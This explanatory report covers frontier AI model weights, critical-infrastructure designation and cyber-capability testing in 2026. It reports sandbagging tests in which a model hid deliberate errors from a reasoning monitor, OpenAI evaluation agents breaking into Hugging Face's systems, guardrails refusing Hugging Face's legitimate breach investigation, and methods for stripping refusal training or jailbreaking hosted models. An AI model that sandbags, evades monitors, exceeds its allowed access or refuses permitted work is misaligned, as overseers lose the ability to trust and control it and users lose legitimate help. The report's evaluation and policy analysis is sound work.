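# Treating frontier AI as critical infrastructure and controlling the distribution of model weights

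## What model weights are and what "critical infrastructure" means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help, which makes them useful both to people who defend computer systems and to people who attack them. Developers and governments therefore have to decide who may use such a model and who, if anyone outside the company that trained it, may hold a copy. One proposal is to treat frontier AI as critical infrastructure, a legal category that in the United States includes energy and water systems. Another is to restrict the distribution of the models. The two proposals often appear together, but they address different risks.

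The set of frontier models changes quickly. Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026 in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. By August, the press was measuring cyber ability against two models that were not on his list, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most laws define frontier models by the number of computing operations used in training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Sexton cites a projection that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, and he prefers definitions based on what a model can do.

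### Weights, training and inference

A model of this kind is a very large calculation. Text enters as numbers, passes through layers of simple processing units, and leaves as numbers that software turns back into text. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described weights in its 2024 report on open models as the numerical values that a model has learned during training. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Everything the model can do, from translating Portuguese to finding a bug in a web server, depends on the same set of weights, so its dangerous abilities are not stored in a separate file.

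Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which uses much less computing power, the developer refines the model by rewarding good answers, penalising bad ones and teaching it to refuse some requests. Post-training can change a model a great deal. The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, on the same base model as its predecessor, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. Scores on tests of cyber exploitation more than doubled, and the company wrote that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected.

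Inference means using a trained model to get an answer. It doesn't change the weights or require contact with whoever trained the model, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can do it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them, though running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several high-end chips.

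### From internal use to published weights

Developers choose how much of a model to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public. Four steps in this range account for most of the difference in the potential for misuse.

| Step | Monitor use | Refuse requests | Fix faults | Withdraw the model |
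|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use: only the developer's staff and systems run it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access: approved users reach it through a server | Yes, and the developer knows who each user is | Yes, with looser rules for trusted users if the developer wishes | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, from one user or from all |
| General hosted access: anyone with an account reaches it through a server | Yes, across a much larger and less familiar crowd | Yes, though some users find ways round | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, though a banned user may open a new account |
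| Published weights: anyone may download it | No | Only through refusal training, which users can remove | Only for users who choose to install the new version | No |

Internal use gives the developer the most control and outsiders the least information. With hosted access, whether vetted or general, the weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can check every request, for example with a filter that blocks harmful content or a monitor that flags suspicious accounts.

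These checks are imperfect. Users find prompts that get around a hosted model's refusals ("jailbreaks"), and NTIA noted that some customers can weaken its safeguards through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. Developers can also transfer a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the stronger model's outputs. This works even when the stronger model's weights are secret, and closing an account does not retrieve the outputs its owner has already collected.

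*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, suggests that developers consider intermediate arrangements, either staged release or controlled downloads for approved users. Controlled downloads let the developer choose who receives the weights, but once someone has a copy, the developer can do little more than enforce a contract.

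GLM-5.3 went from vetted access to published weights within weeks. Z.ai first let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments and held the weights back for two weeks of safety testing, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai limited sensitive exploit features to vetted partners during the rollout, according to eWeek's article *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai can enforce this restriction only while the model runs on its own servers, and the company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

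### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. This gives delay a value of its own: a developer that waits can still publish next month, while a developer that publishes has made the decision for good. (Waiting has a cost as well, since defenders go without the model in the meantime.)

Published weights are hard to withdraw because people copy them. In early September 2026 Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 over the previous month. It also listed 37 quantized versions, which store each weight less precisely to save space. One organisation can download a model many times, so there are probably far fewer holders than downloads, but Z.ai has no way to reach them all. Deleting the Hugging Face page would deter many casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*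 grants, but a determined user would look for a copy elsewhere. Some releases never had a central page to delete. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which published a model through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

Governments have some leverage over large models, such as one with 753 billion weights, because these models tend to run in commercial data centres, where governments can send the operator a takedown request. But each government has this leverage only within its own jurisdiction, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest.

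Most of the safeguards on a hosted model are not part of its weights. Identity checks, filters and usage logs are separate programs that run beside the model, so a download of the weights does not include them. A developer can publish a filter along with the model, but users can leave it off. Refusal training is part of the weights, but it is easy to undo. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples reversed it, and other work in which attackers got the model to write those examples for them. They also report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken methods meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this, but a single capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

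The strongest known defence is for the developer to remove hazardous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning than defences that developers add after training. It is doubtful how well this could work for hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program well.

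### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a clinic lets patients read their test results on a website. Each result has its own web address ending in a number, and a patient who logs in sees result 1041. The programmer forgot to make the site check that a result belongs to the person asking for it, so a patient who changes the number to 1042 can read a stranger's result. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should prevent. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, such as a short script that tries every number up to 100,000 and saves the results it finds. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it don't know about it, because they have had zero days to repair it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, in this case by adding the check.

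A patch protects only the clinics that install it. Until they do, it may help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders only if someone writes the patches and thousands of organisations apply them, while an attacker needs only one clinic that hasn't. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers can repair these flaws, but attackers can exploit any they learn about first.

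Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are also different skills. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, but much worse than both at developing exploits.

### Harm from loss and harm from spread

The US definition of critical infrastructure dates from October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section applies the term to systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The same section makes it national policy that disruptions be rare, brief and manageable. The Congressional Research Service, in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), calls this definition asset-centric and consequence-oriented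 because officials identify an asset and consider what would happen if it stopped working. It compares this approach to that of Allied planners in the Second World War, who looked for the industrial plants whose destruction would cripple the enemy's war economy.

A capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires extra safeguards, is instead based on what people could do with the model if they got hold of it. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones because publishing the weights gives every kind of user the same ability at once, with no way to choose who gets access.

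These tests can disagree about the same model. Consider a hypothetical, unremarkable model that processes prescriptions in most of the country's hospitals. It cannot write an exploit, so no cyber threshold applies to it, but its failure would cause a national emergency. A second hypothetical model finished training last week, can break into most hospital networks, and has no customers yet. The statutory definition would not cover it, because hardly anyone outside the company would notice if the only copy were destroyed, but its spread could still be a disaster.

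Theft of model weights doesn't fit the statute well. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original model running, so the theft causes neither incapacity nor destruction, even if its consequences are grave.

### Protection, assured access and limited spread

Protecting a model means guarding it against theft and disruption. One measure is to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a file the size of GLM-5.3 would take about 87 days to copy out, which gives the owner time to notice the theft.

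Assured access serves those who depend on the model. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes protecting assets from resilience, which means using contingency plans and spare capacity to keep a function going when an asset fails. A hospital that relies on an AI model could keep a second model from another supplier and regularly practice switching to it. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would be a good backup because no supplier can withdraw it. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in 2026 while investigating a breach of its systems. Axios reported that guardrails on US frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2.

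Limiting spread means keeping a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. The obvious measure is to give access only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with a restricted model in its Project Glasswing programme.

Arguments for designation tend to combine the first two aims. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the President to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. It raises concerns about stolen weights and about banks, agencies and power companies now relying on AI services. Neither concern determines whether a developer should publish its weights.

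The aims also conflict. Good security limits the spread of the weights, but only until the owner decides to publish them. Running the model in more data centres makes the service harder to knock out but gives thieves more places to steal the weights from. Vetted access works because the developer can cut a user off, which a hospital or grid operator that relies on the model has good reason to fear.

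## Measuring whether a model has a dangerous cyber capability

The case for limiting a model's spread depends on what the model can do. Developers assess this by testing the model and comparing the results with a capability threshold they wrote in advance. The cyber thresholds are a sentence or two long, and no test matches any of them exactly, so someone always has to judge how far a laboratory result applies to real networks.

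### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. Both refer to "hardened" targets, meaning systems with more than the usual protections.

| Level | A model reaches it if | OpenAI must then | Models at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model during development, and add safeguards against misuse before release | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5.6 Cyber |
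| Critical | With no human help, it can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems; or, from a general goal alone, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Apply safeguards during development as well, and halt development until it has specified adequate ones | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026. It later gave the GPT-5.6 models the same rating and had evidence that they fell short of the next level, Critical. In OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox, one of these models, Sol, identified bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete exploit on its own. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which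 it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, received the same rating in November, as Mehraj reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

High and Critical are closer than the table suggests. OpenAI's plainer description of High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds a lot like Critical. The remaining difference is that Critical requires a model to do this across many systems, at every severity level, and without human guidance. A tester can check the last requirement by keeping people out of the run. Breadth is harder to check because "many" is undefined.

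Other companies define the threshold differently. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A tester would therefore have to estimate the number of attackers and their aims as well as the model's skill. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold. When Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead made a comparison with people, stating that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. A rating of High at one company therefore has no exact equivalent at the others.

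### Hacking puzzles

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must exploit a deliberate weakness in a small, self-contained system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers can check for the flag automatically, so they can run many challenges with little effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses challenges at several levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

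Puzzles quickly stop being useful as a test. Once the best models solve nearly all of them, the test is saturated and can no longer show which model is better or by how much. OpenAI reported a score of 76% on its own challenges in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that by September 2026 the company had retired them as saturated, along with a second test it had used to identify High models. One replacement, in which a model must analyse 262 compiled programs without seeing the source code, was already nearly saturated when it was introduced. With four tries at each program, Astra solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

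Even a perfect puzzle score would not show that a model had reached either of OpenAI's levels. Every puzzle has a solution, and most need only one skill at a time, while a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. Puzzles are better for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that cannot solve beginner puzzles is very unlikely to break into a hardened network.

### Finding flaws in real software

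Tests on real software are closer to what the thresholds describe. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to turn each into a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, though it received full marks for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeded. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that some of the test material had been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different one.

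To get round this, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and found two zero-days in the process. A further test used 22 challenges, nearly all built on zero-days that OpenAI is still reporting to the software's maintainers. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

The trials closest to the Critical wording targeted a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's specialists told Astra to compromise each one and gave it the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They could stop the model for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra first broke the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, and asked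 Astra to adapt its exploit. OpenAI reports that the model built complete chains of exploits against both the browser and the operating system, and cites these results in its decision to call the model Critical. Two products are a small sample of "many hardened real-world critical systems", but both are among the better-defended software in common use, so a model that can break them can probably break many others.

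For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied more on flaws the model had found in software already in use. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. It named three cases, all since patched: a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a group of flaws in the core of Linux. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Outsiders cannot work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, they can check that it had them in April.

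Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reported that roughly 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by scanning their own code. The announcement does not state how many of the flaws anyone outside the programme confirmed, how many the partners patched, or how many reports were false alarms. Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, which suggests that many were still waiting. The total is strong evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but weaker evidence about whether it crosses a danger threshold, because the partners chose the code, knew it well and sorted through the results.

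Assessments by the people who maintain the software are better evidence than the finder's own count. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google fixed a flaw in V8 that OpenAI's researchers had found with GPT-5.6 Cyber, and listed it in the public register of vulnerabilities. The researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity and has begun to fix, though that number also comes from OpenAI. Mehraj also reports OpenAI's claim of working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI said the model helped develop these exploits, so they do not show what it can do alone.

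### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a model can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, the model completed the range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

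AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

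Neither range has defenders or the usual defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Even completing The Last Ones on every attempt would not show that a model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which is one of the two ways to reach OpenAI's High level. The other way, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, doesn't require a hardened target.

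### How much ten attempts can show

Going from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 looks like a doubling in ability, but ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of finishing the range, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. The probability of exactly k successes in ten attempts is then

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. The exact 95% interval contains the values of p that fit reasonably well with the observed result. For three successes, the lower limit is the value of p at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper limit is the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 65%.

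| Model | Range | Finished attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap between 26% and 65%. Overlap alone doesn't prove that the two rates are the same, so it helps to compare them directly. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, as its finishing Cooling Tower suggests, but twenty attempts are too few to establish that. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a true difference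 between success rates of 30% and 60%.

The exact success rate hardly matters when an attacker can retry without consequences, because the attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). At 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still about 50%. Against a network with a competent security team, a failed attempt may expose the attacker, so the success rate on a single try matters much more. The two ranges leave out this situation.

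The interval also doesn't cover the variation between one company's network and the next, because all ten attempts took place on the same network. It describes only how reliably the model beats The Last Ones, and more attempts on that network wouldn't change this.

### A hardened range with no planted route

AISI designed its next major test, Zero Energy, to be much harder. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. A US security company helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It told the models what to gain control of and gave no further guidance.

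On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. This result is far more decisive than the earlier ones, but it covers only one network. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, which can overstate a model's success rate.

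GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, the 84 attempts needed to compare two versions properly (42 with each) would cost about $14,000, so cost is a poor reason to stop at ten attempts.

Zero Energy closely resembles the second route to OpenAI's Critical level, in which a model, given a general goal, devises a new attack on a hardened target. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on earlier ranges. The results also match OpenAI's ratings. Sol, rated High, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical, succeeded. This is the best outside support for OpenAI's judgement so far, although AISI has not yet published results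 on this range for any other developer's models.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network had no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one.

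The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for the models, which might do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering them, but not for the test setting, because the missing defenders and the configuration mistake both made success more likely. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

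### Length of task

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each of its narrower hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. It refers to the expert's time, and the model may take more or less.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate, based on models since late 2024, was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on general software tasks.

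Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration, partly because its test has too few long tasks to measure their limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without failures on long tasks, testers can't see where a model's reliability begins to drop. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks.

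AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task, compared with the 100 million it allows on its ranges. The limit keeps results comparable between models but makes the newer ones look weaker than they are. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

A time horizon can help a government decide how often to test. With a doubling time under five months, the horizon could double twice between annual reviews. It cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold, because neither of OpenAI's levels includes task length in its definition.

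### Low scores and companies' own verdicts

A confirmed success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the tester didn't draw out everything the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. A small token budget, weak supporting software, or a model's tendency to refuse requests about hacking can cause it. AISI therefore tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Testing models at full strength is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Low scores can also become outdated without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a cyber range that the earlier version could not.

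A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it could catch Astra sandbagging, OpenAI instructed the model to answer questions badly and hide this from a monitor that read its written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that if the model did try, the company probably could not catch it reliably. Outside testers may have even less evidence to work with. When AISI evaluated Astra on long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

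This matters most when a company decides that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and rates its own models. An internal group advises on the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The company can also change the rules. In August 2026, with its models at or near the Critical level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but lets OpenAI decide what is adequate. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and then judged them sufficient for release.

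OpenAI hired an outside security company, Irregular, to test Astra. The British and American government institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A government can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as it likes, but it needs the developer's cooperation to do the same with a hosted model, because only the developer can switch off the safeguards or provide an unreleased version.

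## Estimating what restriction gains the public

A model that can break into hardened networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't follow that the public gains when a developer keeps the model from most people. The public-interest case for restriction rests on five claims:

1. The dangerous capability is real.
2. Misuse harms people whom the developer does not compensate.
3. Restriction delays attackers.
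4. Defenders use the delay to fix flaws.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

The tests of Mythos Preview and the Astra models are good evidence that the capability is real, at least against networks without active defenders. The other claims depend on how developers, attackers and defenders behave, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### Who pays for misuse

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and a criminal gang uses them to shut down a hospital's records system. The hospital pays for the repairs and its patients wait for treatment, but the developer pays nothing unless somebody traces the attack to its model and wins a lawsuit, which is hard when the gang ran the model on its own machines. Economists call such a cost an externality, and because the developer doesn't bear it, the developer has too little reason to avoid it. A company that hosts its own model has more to lose, because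 it can see which account made the requests and its customers may ask why it didn't stop the requests.

The benefits of release also reach people who never pay the developer. When a volunteer uses a free model to fix a flaw in an open-source library, everyone who runs that library is safer. A developer that considers only its own revenue could therefore release too freely or too cautiously. That is a good reason to give someone outside the company a say in the decision, but it doesn't show whether the model should be restricted.

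### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from other available tools. A model that can find flaws in web servers adds little if attackers already have a free scanner that finds the same flaws.

NTIA applied this test in its 2024 report on open weights. It concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was not enough either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restricting them in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. It also advised officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction works best during that time, since publication cannot be undone.

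NTIA based its finding on the evidence available in 2024, before any model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. The finding is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, though the method still works.

The method's weakness is that its result depends on the baseline. A new model may add very little risk compared with last month's best open-weight model. But if each release passes because it is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, ten releases can add up to a large increase in risk that nobody assessed. A government setting a general policy should therefore look at the whole series of releases as well as the latest one.

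The objection that public models could already reproduce Mythos Preview's findings has some merit, and its strength also depends on the choice of baseline. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an academic test on 898 real vulnerabilities in which Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. But the public version of GPT-5.5 restricts high-risk cyber requests, so an ordinary user could not simply repeat that performance. Reproducing a finding is also easier than making it, because a model that receives the faulty code and a hint that something is wrong with it doesn't have to search an entire operating system first.

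Companies' use of the models is probably better evidence than either argument. Mosk compared the firms that had Mythos Preview with 26 large firms outside China that did not have it but could use any public model. The firms with Mythos Preview increased their disclosures of flaws by about 40% relative to the others. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that Mythos Preview provided a benefit beyond that of public models.

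### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was AISI's first published comparison of open and closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

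AISI had also estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

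In the joint British and American assessment, NIST reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could not gain full control of the target through any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable models did so through 20 on average. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with an average of about 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder.

GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But the leading models had improved by then. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading US systems by about four months.

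Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. If the two models are about equal at building exploits, the partners had a head start of about five months.

### The Vals experiment

An experiment that Wired reported in November 2026 found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes the two simulated environments built by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. In the simpler one, the model had to enter a company's network through its public website. In the harder one, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another organisation's systems. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, available only through a restricted programme, achieved about 81% of the objectives, while an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

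The two models differed much more in the harder scenario than in their overall scores. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario (87%), and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If Vals scored both scenarios in the same way, OpenAI's model must have done worse in the simpler scenario than in the harder one, while DeepSeek's must have done better in the simpler one. That fits Mediafax's statement that DeepSeek's model equalled or slightly beat OpenAI's in some trials. So the open-weight model was competitive at getting into a single network but clearly weaker at moving from one organisation to the next.

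DeepSeek was also much cheaper, at $2 to $3 per attempt compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. An attacker could make at least 15 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of the most expensive Sol run. Where failed attempts carry no penalty, extra attempts can make up for a good deal of missing skill.

Two simulated environments are too few to show that the gap has closed. The comparison also used GPT-6 Sol, not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, the models OpenAI has rated Critical.

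### Whether restriction causes the delay

Critics of restriction, including ORF Middle East, argue that the frontier will advance whatever American companies do. ORF Middle East says DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have disproved the assumption that withholding US models slows progress everywhere. These models do show that a restriction cannot keep a capability scarce for long, but a five-month delay can still be useful if defenders have enough to do in that time.

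Chinese developers would lag behind US companies to some extent even without restriction, because they need time to train their models. Restriction deserves credit only for the extra delay it causes, which nobody can observe directly. That delay might be large if Chinese developers learn from the outputs of US models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is right, keeping a model away from most users would lengthen the lag, because there would be fewer outputs to copy.

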